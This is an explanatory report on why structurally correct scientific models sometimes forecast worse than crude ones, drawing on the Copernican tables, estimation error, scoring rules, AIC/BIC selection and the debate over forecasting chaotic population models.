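# When the structurally correct model predicts worse than a crude one

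## What counts as a structurally correct model, and how its predictions are scored

People judge a scientific model by whether it describes how a system works, meaning what the parts are and how they act on one another, and by how well it forecasts what the system will do next. A good description usually brings good forecasts, but ecologists, weather forecasters, economists, epidemiologists, linguists and protein scientists have all worked with models of a mechanism that forecast worse than a rule of thumb, a fitted curve or a table of past frequencies. These exceptions matter because a forecasting score is often the main evidence about whether a model's structure is correct. Researchers in artificial intelligence face this problem when they ask whether a system that predicts well has also learned how the thing it predicts works.

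### Copernicus, Ptolemy and their tables

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a model that put the Sun at the centre and made the Earth one of the planets. Claudius Ptolemy's rival model, from the second century, kept the Earth still and moved each planet on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travelled around a larger circle. Copernicus had the better arrangement. His model fixed the relative sizes of the planets' orbits, whereas Ptolemy could scale each planet's circles separately.

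Astronomers made their forecasts from tables. Followers of Ptolemy had the thirteenth-century Alfonsine Tables. The tables Copernicus printed were neither complete nor very practical, according to the University of Cambridge's *Copernicus and Astronomical Tables*, and later astronomers mostly took his numbers from the Prutenic Tables, which Erasmus Reinhold published in 1551. The historian Owen Gingerich worked out where the planets had been in the sixteenth century and plotted the errors of almanacs from both camps. His *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975) reports errors of about the same size before and after Copernicus. For Mars, the Ptolemaic almanacs were sometimes wrong by as much as 5°, ten times the width of the full Moon, and the Copernican tables were wrong by nearly 5° in 1625. The Copernican model was also no simpler, since it needed 18 circles to move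 the Sun, Moon and planets along the sky, while Ptolemy's needed 15.

There is a serious case against this usual verdict. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the age, spent decades recording the predictions of each set of tables beside his own observations. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* tallies those notes. For the longitudes of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn (their positions along the Sun's yearly path), Copernicus was closer in 116 of 148 comparisons. Ptolemy was closer in 84 of 132 comparisons for their latitudes (their distance above or below that path), and in 54 of 73 for the Sun. *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* concludes that Copernicus was better on balance. It also objects to the economist Gregory Mankiw, who used the story as a parable for macroeconomics in 1990 and said that Ptolemy's system had been superior for predicting the planets. The tallies do not support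 his claim. But they are weaker evidence for Copernicus than they appear, because Tycho often compared the tables on neighbouring days. Of the 59 longitude comparisons for Mars, 31 come from just two years, 1591 and 1593. The counts also leave out the size of the errors. Ptolemy was closer in 16 of the 46 longitude comparisons for Saturn, but 15 of those 16 fell in early 1600, and in none of the 15 was he closer by more than a twelfth of a degree. When Copernicus was closer, it was typically by two degrees.

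So the figures support little beyond "not clearly more accurate". Many historians go further and hold that no evidence available before 1600 favoured either system. Crupi (2025) disagrees in *The Case of Early Copernicanism*, arguing that some known facts followed from Copernicus's arrangement without special adjustment. This argument concerns how a theory achieves its successes, so it can hold even if the two systems' tables were equally accurate.

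The cause of the error in the Copernican tables is easier to settle. In August 1593 Tycho found Mars more than 4° ahead of its predicted Copernican position and more than 5° behind its Ptolemaic one. *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* (Gingerich, 2011) traces the Copernican error to the Earth's motion. Copernicus had put the Sun in the right place and let the other planets speed up as they neared it, but he had the Earth move at constant speed around an off-centre circle, a leftover from Ptolemy's epicycles. Johannes Kepler halved the offset and let the Earth's speed vary, and the largest errors for Mars fell from nearly 5° to about half a degree. His elliptical orbits then reduced them to about two arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree. AI researchers now set those orbits against Newton's forces as rival accounts of what a neural network has learned.

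Ptolemy's model could also have predicted better while keeping its wrong arrangement. It contained two small shifts away from perfect circles, which he set equal. Rushkin (2015), in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion*, shows that choosing the shifts better would have matched the observations much more closely, and suggests that this might have delayed Kepler's ellipses by some decades. *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985) calculates that a Copernican model built from circles could have fit even Tycho's data with one or two extra epicycles and some changes that Kepler had already made.

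### Four grades of correctness

A structurally correct model is one whose parts and relations match those that produce the data. A crude model predicts from regularities in past data without representing the mechanism. For example, a crude model might predict no rain in July because there was none in the last twenty Julys, and such a model often predicts well. Ptolemy's system doesn't fit neatly into either category. It offered a mechanism, though a wrong one, but many astronomers used it like a flexible curve fitted to the observations. The anonymous preface to Copernicus's own book recommended treating his system the same way, accepting any hypothesis that gave the right positions.

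Almost no model of a real system is fully correct, so we need to distinguish degrees of correctness. In this report, a parameter is a fixed number in a model's equations, such as the length of a pendulum.

| Grade | How correct the model is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True equations and true parameters | A programmer simulates a pendulum and forecasts it with the same program |
| 2 | True equations, fitted parameters | A second person has the program's equations but must work out the length from recorded swings |
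| 3 | Right mechanism, incomplete or approximated | A physicist forecasts a real pendulum and leaves out air resistance |
| 4 | Mechanism itself disputed | An analyst forecasts sales by assuming that shoppers weigh every cost and benefit, which many psychologists doubt |

Grade 1 hardly exists outside simulations. Copernicus's model belongs in grade 3. Much of the argument over particular cases is about which grade a model belongs in. Defenders of a losing model say its mechanism was right and blame bad luck in the data, while critics say the mechanism was never right.

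Even a model with a perfect mechanism needs other things to forecast well, such as accurate parameter values. Suppose the second person in the table sets the simulated pendulum's length 1% too high. The time for one full swing, there and back, grows with the square root of the length, so every swing in the forecast takes about 0.5% too long. After ten swings the forecast is off by only a twentieth of a swing, but after a hundred it is off by half a swing and puts the weight on the left when it is on the right. Someone who knew no physics and always predicted the pendulum's average position, hanging straight down, would by then be making errors half as large, and would have become more accurate than the model at around the 33rd swing.

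The length is a parameter. The forecaster could also have been wrong about the starting conditions, by misreading the pendulum's release angle, or about the inputs, which are influences from outside the model. If someone is going to push the pendulum on the fiftieth swing, the forecaster can use the equations to calculate the effect of the push, but not to predict that it will happen.

### Test data, horizons and baselines

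A fair test uses data that played no part in building the model, because a model with enough adjustable parts can match almost any past. Forecasters set the parameters on one portion of the record, the fitting data, and score the forecasts on another, the test data. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, lists a close fit to the fitting data among the things that should not count as evidence for a method, and notes that forecasters, including academics, often break such rules. The best test data come from events that have not yet happened when the forecast is made. Kepler, who died in 1630, predicted that Mercury would pass across the face of the Sun in 1631, and it did. Gingerich (2005) writes that this success drew attention to his tables, which people had found very hard to use.

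The horizon is how far ahead a forecast reaches, and it can determine which model is more accurate. In the pendulum example, the forecast that is more accurate at the tenth swing is less accurate at the hundredth. A claim that one model "predicts better" is therefore incomplete without the horizon.

A model's predictions are also compared with a baseline, which is the simplest forecast the model ought to beat. Two common baselines are "no change", which repeats the latest value, and the historical average, which uses the mean of everything so far. No change is hard to beat a day ahead when a quantity drifts slowly, and the average is hard to beat a year ahead when a quantity keeps returning to its usual level. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, cites a finding by Steve Morlidge that half of the forecasts made across several businesses were no better than a no-change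 forecast.

### The scores

A predictive score is a number that grades forecasts against test data. For each of the scores below, lower is better.

**Root mean squared error** suits forecasts that consist of a single number. Take each miss, square it, average the squares, and take the square root:

RMSE = √[ (1/M) × Σ (forecast − outcome)² ], where M is the number of forecasts.

Root mean squared error is in the units of the quantity being forecast, such as degrees, dollars or cases. Mean squared error is the same measure without the square root. Squaring weights large misses heavily, so one miss of 10 adds as much as a hundred misses of 1. Armstrong advises against mean squared error altogether, but it remains standard in many fields.

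**The log score** suits probability forecasts. It is −log(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The penalty is zero if p is 100% and rises steeply as p shrinks. If p is zero, the penalty is infinite, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) points out for yes-or-no forecasts.

Perplexity, the usual measure for language models, is the exponential of the average log score per word (or word fragment) in a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

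**The weighted interval score** comes from epidemic forecasting. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the need for it. The log score requires a full set of probabilities, and teams forecasting COVID-19 were mostly publishing ranges instead, such as "an 80% chance of between 100 and 200 admissions". Each range gets a score equal to its width, plus a penalty if the outcome lands outside:

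interval score = width + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome missed the range)

Here α is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome outside the range, which is 0.2 for an 80% range. If 230 people are admitted, the range from 100 to 200 scores 100 + 10 × 30 = 400. A more cautious range from 80 to 240 contains the outcome, so it scores only its width, 160. If 150 people had been admitted, the narrow range would have scored better, with 100 against 160.

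The weighted interval score combines the interval scores for several ranges with the absolute error of the median, the forecaster's middle estimate. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026), which tests epidemic forecasts, uses eleven ranges, from 10% to 98%, and multiplies each interval score by α/2. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) uses the same weighting. The score is in cases or admissions, and Bracher and colleagues describe it as extending absolute error to probabilistic forecasts.

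### Two scores, two winners

The choice of score can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose it rains five days in a row. Forecaster A gave a 50% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B gave 90% for the first four days and then, misled by a clear evening, 1% for the fifth. Root mean squared error counts each rainy day as 1 and is calculated from how far each probability fell short of it.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
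|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain, days 1 to 4 | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of rain, day 5 | 50% | 1% |
| Root mean squared error | 0.50 | **0.45** |
| Average log score | **0.69** | 1.01 |
| Perplexity | **2.0** | 2.7 |

B does better on squared error, where the penalty for a single day can't exceed 1. A does better on the log score, which has no such limit, so B's one confident mistake outweighs four good days. Neither score is wrong. A farmer who can tolerate one soaking might prefer B, but one who would lose the whole harvest should prefer A.

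Statisticians require scores of this kind to be at least proper, which means that forecasters can expect their best result by reporting exactly the probabilities they believe. With a strictly proper score, the true probabilities have a better expected score than any others, as *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) sets out. A forecaster who has extra information and makes the best possible use of it can also expect to beat one who lacks it. Knowing the mechanism is extra information, so a structurally correct model should predict better than a crude one if that knowledge is used as well as possible.

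The guarantee applies only to a grade 1 model with the right starting conditions and inputs. It doesn't hold below that level, because a forecaster who has the right mechanism but the wrong numbers is not making the best possible use of the mechanism. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the true model comes first in the long run on any proper score, but different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. This matters here because nearly every comparison between a structurally correct model and a crude one is between imperfect forecasts.

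A structurally correct model might predict worse than a crude one for six likely reasons. The first is estimation error, where limited, noisy data distort a true model's parameters enough to cause more prediction error than a simpler model's false assumptions do. In some systems, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until the forecast is useless. The model may also include detail that nobody can measure well enough or compute in time to use. The world may change, most damagingly through a location shift, which is a lasting change in the average level around which a variable moves. The forecast may depend on inputs from outside the model that someone has to guess. Finally, the score may barely reflect structure if models with very different mechanisms give nearly the same values for the one quantity it measures.

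## Estimation error: when a false but smaller model predicts better

Each parameter that a forecaster fits to noisy data adds some estimation error to the forecast. A smaller model that leaves out a real but weak influence is false, but it sometimes predicts better because omitting the influence adds less error than estimating it would.

### Noise, bias and estimation variance

Suppose a researcher repeats the same study many times. Each time they collect n fresh observations, fit the same model and forecast the same new case. The forecasts vary, because the data vary. Their average squared error splits exactly into three parts:

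expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + estimation variance

The noise variance is how much the outcome scatters around its true average when the inputs are fixed, and no model can remove it. Bias is the gap between the average of all those forecasts and the true average outcome. It comes from a model with the wrong form, and more data doesn't remove it. Estimation variance is the scatter of the forecasts around their own average. It grows with the number of fitted parameters and shrinks as n rises. The parts add up because the noise in the new case is independent of the noise in the fitting data.

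Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses this split to distinguish explanation from prediction, which scientists often conflate. A scientist who wants to explain a process tries to keep bias low, while one who wants to predict it tries only to minimize the sum of squared bias and estimation variance, and will accept some bias if the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

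### A true model that loses

Take a true model with two predictors:

y = b1x1 + b2x2 + noise

Here y might be a field's crop yield, x1 the season's sunshine and x2 its temperature. The false model omits x2. Both predictors have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is r, and the noise has variance σ². The forecaster fits each model by least squares, choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. The forecaster then predicts new outcomes at the same n pairs of predictor values used for fitting.

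The true model has no bias. Its estimation variance is 2σ²/n, because each of its two fitted coefficients absorbs the noise in one of n independent directions and so adds σ²/n.

true model's error = σ² + 2σ²/n

The false model has one coefficient, so its estimation variance is only σ²/n. Omitting x2 biases the model, but x1 reduces the bias by partly standing in for x2. The best guess of x2 from x1 is r·x1, so the model misses only b2 times the remainder, x2 − r·x1, which has variance 1 − r².

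false model's error = σ² + σ²/n + b2²(1 − r²)

The false model therefore wins when the squared bias is smaller than the variance it saves:

n × b2² × (1 − r²) < σ²

Let b2 = 0.5, r = 0.9 and σ² = 4. The squared bias is 0.25 × 0.19 = 0.0475, whatever the sample size.

| Observations | True model: estimation variance | True model: total error | False model: estimation variance + bias² | False model: total error |
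|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.400 | 4.400 | 0.200 + 0.0475 | **4.248** |
| 50 | 0.160 | 4.160 | 0.080 + 0.0475 | **4.128** |
| 100 | 0.080 | **4.080** | 0.040 + 0.0475 | 4.088 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | **4.008** | 0.004 + 0.0475 | 4.052 |

The false model predicts better until n = 4/0.0475, or about 84 observations. At 50 observations, it has a fifth less avoidable error than the correct model. Its total error is less than 1% lower because 4 units of each model's total are noise that no forecaster can avoid.

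In other words, the false model predicts better exactly when the true b2 is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. That standard error is σ/√(n(1 − r²)), the typical distance between the fitted value and the true one. At n = 50 it is 0.65, while the true b2 is 0.5, and the true model estimates b2 with the wrong sign about 22% of the time.

The reversal comes at 84 observations wherever the forecaster tests, even at predictor values where sunshine and temperature don't move together, as long as b1 and b2 themselves don't change. At any new pair of values, the gap between the two models' squared errors is (x2 − r·x1)² times the difference between b2² and the squared standard error of its estimate, so the choice of test values changes only the size of the gap. Below 84 observations the false model even gives a better estimate of b1. At n = 50 the mean squared error of that estimate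 is 0.28, against 0.42 for the true model. The false model's coefficient for x1 centres on b1 + 0.45, but it varies much less from sample to sample. With 1,000 observations the bias is plain, because the coefficient is still about 0.45 too high while its standard error has fallen to 0.06.

Under the grading used here, the model that predicts worse is grade 2, with true equations and fitted parameters, and the model that predicts better is an incomplete model of grade 3. A grade 1 model, with the true values of b1 and b2, would have an error of 4.000 and would never predict worse than the incomplete model.

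The true equations also predict better if the forecaster fits them differently. If the forecaster keeps x2, multiplies its fitted coefficient by 0.37 and refits the coefficient of x1 to match, the error at n = 50 falls to 4.110, which is lower than that of either model in the table. The ideal multiplier depends on b2 and σ², which are unknown in practice, so forecasters approximate it with regularisation, a family of methods that pull coefficients towards zero. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, warns that the resulting coefficients are deliberately biased and can mislead anyone who reads them as a description of the mechanism. The false model therefore beats the true equations when they are fitted by least squares, but not when they are fitted as well as possible.

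### How far the result extends

Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007), in *The Use of Simplified or Misspecified Models*, treat linear models with any number of predictors. Their condition, as Shmueli gives it, is that a model omitting q predictors forecasts better when

q × σ² > Σ (the part of the omitted effects that the remaining predictors can't reproduce)²

where the sum runs over the n observations. With q = 1 this is the condition derived above. Shmueli lists the situations in which it holds: very noisy data, small omitted effects, strongly correlated predictors, and a small sample or an omitted variable that barely moved. That last one is easy to overlook. A variable can be central to how a system works and still be worth leaving out, if it happened to stay nearly constant while someone was collecting data.

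Wu and colleagues also note that deciding when to simplify is hard. The condition depends on b2 and σ², and a forecaster whose data are too poor to estimate b2 well will also struggle to tell whether b2 is small enough to drop.

Chemical engineers often have too little data to estimate every parameter in models built from the physics and chemistry of a process. *Obtaining the Best Model Predictions and Parameter Estimates Using Limited Data* (McLean, 2011) describes a common remedy, which is to keep all the equations but estimate only the most important parameters and fix the rest. This can give better predictions than estimating every parameter. But when McLean applied such methods to a batch reactor model, which parameters were chosen for estimation depended on the initial guesses for the parameters' values.

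A simulation shows the same reversal in time series. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, generated data in which each value depended on the ten before it, with influence fading at each step back. They fitted models using anywhere from one to fifteen past values. The true model, with ten, predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations but not with 100 or 500. The condition above gives roughly the right turning point. The tenth coefficient has a size of about 0.03 and its standard error is close to 1/√n, so estimating it should start to improve predictions at around 1,250 observations. When the true model used only three past values, it predicted best at every sample size they tried.

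Fewer parameters do not always give less variance. Del Giudice describes double descent, in which a model's estimation variance rises as the model grows until the model has about as many parameters as data points, and in many cases then falls again. Very large neural networks can therefore have low bias and low variance at once. The argument for small models applies most clearly to models with fewer parameters than observations, which include most of the mechanistic models that scientists fit.

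### AIC and BIC

So far the forecaster has known which model was true. Usually they have to choose among several candidates, and the two best-known rules for choosing have different aims. Both rules measure how badly each model fits, using the likelihood L, which is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. They then add a penalty for each of the K fitted parameters and select the model with the lowest total.

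AIC = −2 log L + 2K

BIC = −2 log L + K log n

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well each fitted model would predict new data, as measured by the log score, without assuming that any candidate is true. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is meant for identifying the true model. It approximates how strongly the data support one model over another, on the assumption that one of them is true. With eight or more observations, BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC does, and its penalty keeps growing with the sample size.

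In the two-predictor example, suppose the forecaster knows the noise variance. AIC then includes x2 if its fitted coefficient is more than 1.41 standard errors from zero, while BIC's threshold is √(log n) standard errors. At n = 100, where the true model predicts slightly better, AIC selects the true model about 38% of the time and BIC about 15%. At n = 1,000, the figures are 98% and 79%. BIC does better when x2 has no effect. AIC still includes x2 16% of the time at any sample size, while BIC includes it less than 1% of the time at n = 1,000 and even less often as n grows.

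Song (2020), in *The AIC-BIC dilemma*, found the same pattern with data from a cubic curve and five candidate polynomials. In 1,000 simulations with 1,000 observations each, BIC chose the right degree 98.5% of the time and AIC 77.5%. Increasing the sample from 250 to 1,000 observations did not improve AIC's success rate.

### Yang's theorem

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no rule can both identify the true model as reliably as BIC and predict as safely as AIC. A rule is consistent if its probability of choosing the true model approaches 1 as the sample size n grows. It is minimax-rate optimal if its worst-case error, over all the truths the candidate models allow, shrinks as fast as any method's can. Error here means squared error beyond the unavoidable noise, and the best possible rate is 1/n. For any consistent rule, n times the worst-case error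 grows without limit, so no consistent rule is minimax-rate optimal.

In the two-predictor example, a consistent rule must almost never include x2 when x2 has no effect, so the threshold for including it, measured in standard errors, has to keep rising with n. If the true b2 is half of BIC's threshold, BIC nearly always drops x2, and the squared bias from dropping it is (log n)/4 times the variance saved. That ratio is 1.7 at a thousand observations and 3.5 at a million. AIC's threshold doesn't change with n, so its worst loss stays within a fixed multiple of the best possible.

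Yang's conditions, which Song sets out, are fairly mild. They assume regression with normally distributed noise and candidate models that are linear in their parameters. At least two candidates must be nested, meaning that the smaller is a special case of the larger. The extra term in the larger model must keep varying as observations accumulate. The smaller model must also include some possible true function that a candidate can reproduce only if it contains the whole smaller model. The error is an average over the predictor values already observed. Yang also showed that averaging the candidates by their Bayesian probabilities doesn't achieve the optimal rate. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves a similar conflict for choosing how many groups a mixed population contains.

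People dispute the theorem's use of the worst case. It lets the truth change with the sample size, so that b2 shrinks as n grows and is always just small enough for the rule to miss. Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, call such sequences extreme and even pathological, and show that the conflict vanishes without them. They have a point, since real effects don't shrink as someone collects more data, and for any fixed b2 a consistent rule selects x2 once the sample is large enough. But a forecaster has one sample and doesn't know b2. With 1,000 observations in the example above, the value halfway to BIC's threshold is about 0.19, which is not a pathological size for a coefficient.

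The loss in predictive accuracy from using a consistent rule can also be made small. Van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, report that BIC misses the best rate by a factor of order log n. The consistent rule they study allows the best-predicting model to change as data accumulate, and it misses by a factor of only about log log n, which grows extremely slowly. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Bridging AIC and BIC*, offer a rule for time series that combines the benefits of AIC and BIC. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because its predictive guarantee doesn't cover the worst case.

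Van der Pas and Grünwald group two kinds of cross-validation with AIC. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each observation from all the others, and the more common version splits the data into a fixed number of parts. Researchers who use these scores to learn which of several nested models has the right structure can keep choosing one that is too large, even with unlimited data.

### When prediction can stand in for explanation

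*Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (Scholz and Bürkner, 2022) is the most direct defence of predictive scores. Scholz and Bürkner simulated 28,800 datasets of 100 observations each, in which a variable x sometimes affected an outcome y. Each dataset also included a cause of both x and y, a cause of y alone, a cause of x alone, and an effect of both. They then fitted 1.7 million models and tested whether the models that scored better on a version of the log score also estimated the effect of x on y more accurately.

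Models that predicted better generally also estimated the effect of x more accurately, provided they contained a suitable set of variables. For outcomes with a lower limit, such as waiting times, better prediction went with a more accurate estimate in 95% to 99% of datasets. For outcomes with limits at both ends, such as proportions, the range was 63% to 94%, partly because some estimates were already too good to improve much. The relationship was less reliable when the models left out the common cause or included the common effect. In many of those cases, the models that predicted better were also more likely to report an effect of x that didn't exist.

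This is consistent with the two-predictor example, because Scholz and Bürkner only compared models that used the same predictors. The models differed in the assumed shape of the noise and in the link function, the curve that converts the weighted sum of the predictors into an expected outcome. Scholz and Bürkner deliberately left out comparisons across different sets of predictors, which they note are known to go wrong. For example, suppose training and job performance both affect who gets promoted. Adding promotion to the model improves predictions of performance but distorts the estimated effect of training.

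The condition that the models be "causally consistent" assumes a great deal. The analyst must already know which variables cause which, well enough to include the common causes and exclude the common effects, and must have measured the ones that matter. That knowledge has to come from outside the data being scored. A predictive score can then help settle the remaining details, such as the shape of the noise. But many scientific disputes are about which causes belong in the model, and these simulations give no reason to trust the better predictor on that question.

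## Chaotic population models: a test in which the truth was known

In the two-predictor example, the true model predicted better once there were enough data. A longer record doesn't always help, because in some systems the standard fitting methods give the true model the wrong parameter values. Ecologists argued over such a case in 2013. In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) generated artificial animal populations from known equations, fitted the same equations to the noisy results and used them to forecast. The fitted parameters were often far from those that had produced the data, and the forecasts were poor. State-space reconstruction, a method that uses no population equations, gave the most accurate short-term forecasts, even when it was given only one of a system's several variables.

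The models that predicted worse were grade 2, and a wrong mechanism can't explain their errors, because the researchers had programmed the mechanism themselves. The title also claims the result for experimental data, but there the equations were grade 3 at best, since nobody knows the true equations of a living population. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* applies the same kind of test, with synthetic data, to epidemics.

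### A population that never settles

The simplest of the four population models in the study was the logistic map:

next population = r × N × (1 − N/K)

N is the current population, r is the growth rate, and K is the population at which crowding would leave no survivors. A small population multiplies by nearly r at each step, and a crowded one grows less or shrinks. With r between 1 and 3, the population settles at one level. From 3 to about 3.5, it cycles between fixed levels. For most values above about 3.57, it is chaotic, rising and falling without ever repeating, even though the formula has no random element.

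Chaotic systems are extremely sensitive to their starting conditions. Here are two populations with r = 3.7 and K = 1 that begin a quarter of a percent apart:

| Step | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.401 |
| 5 | 0.913 | 0.916 |
| 10 | 0.532 | 0.592 |
| 16 | 0.744 | 0.258 |

At this growth rate, a small gap widens by about 40% per step on average. By step 16, someone who had measured the first population as 0.401 would forecast a crash in a population that was doing well.

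### Forecasting from similar moments in the past

State-space reconstruction looks for earlier moments that resemble the present and assumes that what followed them will follow again. Hamilton, Lloyd and Flores (2017), in *Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems*, set out a standard version. Suppose an ecologist has this record of the first population and wants the next value:

0.40, 0.89, 0.37, 0.86, 0.44, 0.91, 0.29, 0.77, 0.66, 0.83, 0.53, 0.92, 0.27

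The ecologist describes the present by the last few values, here the pair (0.92, 0.27), and searches the record for the most similar pairs, which are (0.91, 0.29) and (0.89, 0.37). The values that came after them were 0.77 and 0.86, so the forecast is their average, 0.81, or 0.78 if the closer match gets more weight. The true next value is 0.73. To forecast two steps ahead, the ecologist would average the values that came two steps after each match.

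A pair of past values can also make up for variables that nobody recorded. For example, it's hard to tell how many foxes there are from a count of 500 rabbits, but a fall from 800 rabbits to 500 in a year suggests a lot of foxes. More generally, according to a Carnegie Mellon University lecture, if d variables determine a system's future, 2d + 1 past values of one of them are enough to stand in for all d. That explains how Perretti and colleagues could forecast a system with several variables from a single series. Munch, one of those colleagues, adds in *Noise, nonlinearity, and model-free prediction* (2018) that incomplete data are one reason nonrandom changes get treated as random.

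The method needs good matches, though. Hamilton and colleagues warn that it often predicts badly from short records, which contain few similar moments, and that noise and additional variables make good matches harder to find.

### Why the correct equations fitted badly

Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, repeated the logistic-map part of the study to find out what went wrong. They simulated 50 series of 100 steps each, with a growth rate of 3.7, and used the first 50 steps for fitting and the last 50 for testing. Each step included a random shock to the population of about 0.5%, and each recorded count had measurement noise of about 20%. The standard fit gave growth rates that were too low, in the range where populations are stable, and overestimated the measurement noise.

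A candidate with the right growth rate but a slightly wrong starting size follows the data for a while and then diverges, with peaks where the data have troughs. A candidate whose growth rate produces a stable population soon settles to a flat line near the average. The flat line is closer to the data than the diverging run, so it scores better, and the fit treats the population's real swings as measurement noise. A completely flat line would need noise of roughly 40%, about twice the true figure.

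The true growth rate could match the data better than any flat line, but only from an almost exact starting size. A gap that widens by 40% a step grows more than ten-million-fold over 49 steps, so even without the random shocks, the starting size would have to be right to about eight decimal places. A search is unlikely to find a value that precise. *Statistical inference for dynamical systems* (2012), a review, describes the likelihood of a chaotic system as extremely jagged and reports no general proof that likelihood-based methods approach the true parameters as data accumulate. According to *Rising Above Chaotic Likelihoods* (2014), a forecaster who already knows the parameters can recover the starting state, but finding good parameter values remains a challenge.

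More data would not fix this, although they did in the two-predictor example. A longer series gives the runs more time to diverge, so an even narrower range of starting sizes works.

### Five steps at a time

Hartig and Dormann's remedy was to cut the 50 fitting steps into ten pieces of five and treat the starting size of each piece as a separate unknown. They took the idea from *On Statistical Methods of Parameter Estimation for Deterministically Chaotic Time-Series* (Pisarenko and Sornette, 2004), which found that likelihood fitting of the logistic map works only for short series, perhaps under 25 points. Within a five-step piece, an error in the starting size has only four steps to grow and becomes about four times larger, so a model with the right growth rate stays close to the data even if its starting size is only roughly right.

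This removed nearly all of the bias. The refitted model's forecasts were only slightly worse than those of the logistic map with its true parameters, and its short-term errors were lower than those Perretti and colleagues had published for the model-free methods. Cutting up the series is not strictly correct, as Hartig and Dormann acknowledge, because it ignores that each piece continues the one before. As with regularisation in the two-predictor example, a deliberately imperfect way of fitting the true equations gave better forecasts than the standard one.

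In their reply, Hartig and Dormann make a strong case that the logistic map predicted worse because of how it was fitted, but a weaker one that the true model predicts better than reconstruction. They did not rerun the model-free methods, so they were comparing errors from two different sets of simulations. They also tested only one of the four population models and conjectured that the others would behave the same way.

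Their forecasts also started from the true population size, an advantage no field ecologist has. This followed the original study's procedure, but it matters greatly in a chaotic system. A population of 0.65 becomes 0.84 at the next step. If the count is 20% too high, at 0.78, the same equation with the same parameters predicts 0.63. That error is about as large as the population's usual distance from its average. Combining several counts could reduce the error but not eliminate it.

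### The rejoinder

In their answer, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013), in *The "true model" myth*, accepted that the short-piece method can give reasonable parameter estimates for the logistic map. They then asked whether anyone in ecology ever has the true model. To imitate the usual situation, they generated data from a slightly different equation, the theta-logistic:

next population = r × N × (1 − (N/K)^θ)

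With θ = 1 this is the logistic map. They used θ = 4 and r = 1.8, so crowding has little effect until the population is large, and then a strong one. They fitted the plain logistic map to these data with Hartig and Dormann's method. The fitted models were consistently biased towards stability, although the true dynamics were often chaotic and the data contained no measurement noise. The usual checks still suggested that the fit had converged on a correct model. Reconstruction had much lower forecast error.

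So bias remained and reconstruction still predicted better, but the model it was compared with was now grade 3. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the short-piece method fails when the equations are true. Some of the bias probably came from the shape of the logistic curve. If we choose r and K so that the logistic map peaks at the same population and height as the theta-logistic, the growth rate is about 2.9. The population settles at growth rates below 3, so no fitting method could make a logistic curve with that peak chaotic.

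Perretti and colleagues have the stronger argument about practice, since ecologists work with approximate models and an approximation that looks reasonable can get the dynamics badly wrong. But the original title was about the *correct* model, and on that point Hartig and Dormann have the stronger argument. They repeated in a 2014 conference abstract that their change reverses the result. The original claim still appears in *Interpretable, non-mechanistic forecasting using empirical dynamic modeling and interactive visualization*, which says that a well-tuned model-free method may beat even the correct mechanistic model.

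A later paper, *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, also uses the theta-logistic and defends fitted equations on other grounds. It argues that simple model checks can reveal when a fitted equation's forecast is likely to fail, whereas reconstruction gives forecasts of unknown reliability. One such check is to simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with the real record. Convergence doesn't test this, because it only means that the search has settled on an answer. A fitted model whose population levels off would fail the check against data that keep fluctuating and contain no measurement noise.

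A mechanistic model can also predict real data better than a standard statistical model when its equations are only approximate. *The last word on the Canadian lynx series* (Gelman, 2012) describes an analysis by Cavan Reilly and Angelique Zeringue of a famous record of Canadian lynx numbers. They fitted a simple predator-prey model to the first 80 years and forecast the next 34. The root mean squared error of their forecast was 1,480, against 1,600 for a standard time-series model with more than twice as many parameters. The difference is only 7.5% on a single stretch of data, though Gelman calls the result far better. Reilly and Zeringue also used a weakly informative prior, which mildly discourages implausible parameter values, so careful fitting may have helped here as well.

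Forecasters can also combine the two approaches. Hamilton and colleagues keep some of a model's equations and replace the rest with reconstruction, which usually leaves fewer parameters to estimate. They report that the combination gives better short-term forecasts than either method alone when the forecaster starts with little idea of the parameter values.

### When the average beats the true model

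Hartig and Dormann also made forecasts with the true equations and true parameters, which is a grade 1 model. These forecasts had smaller errors than the biased, stable fits at short horizons but larger errors at long ones. The larger errors came from the way the forecasts were scored, not from the fitting, because the parameters were already correct.

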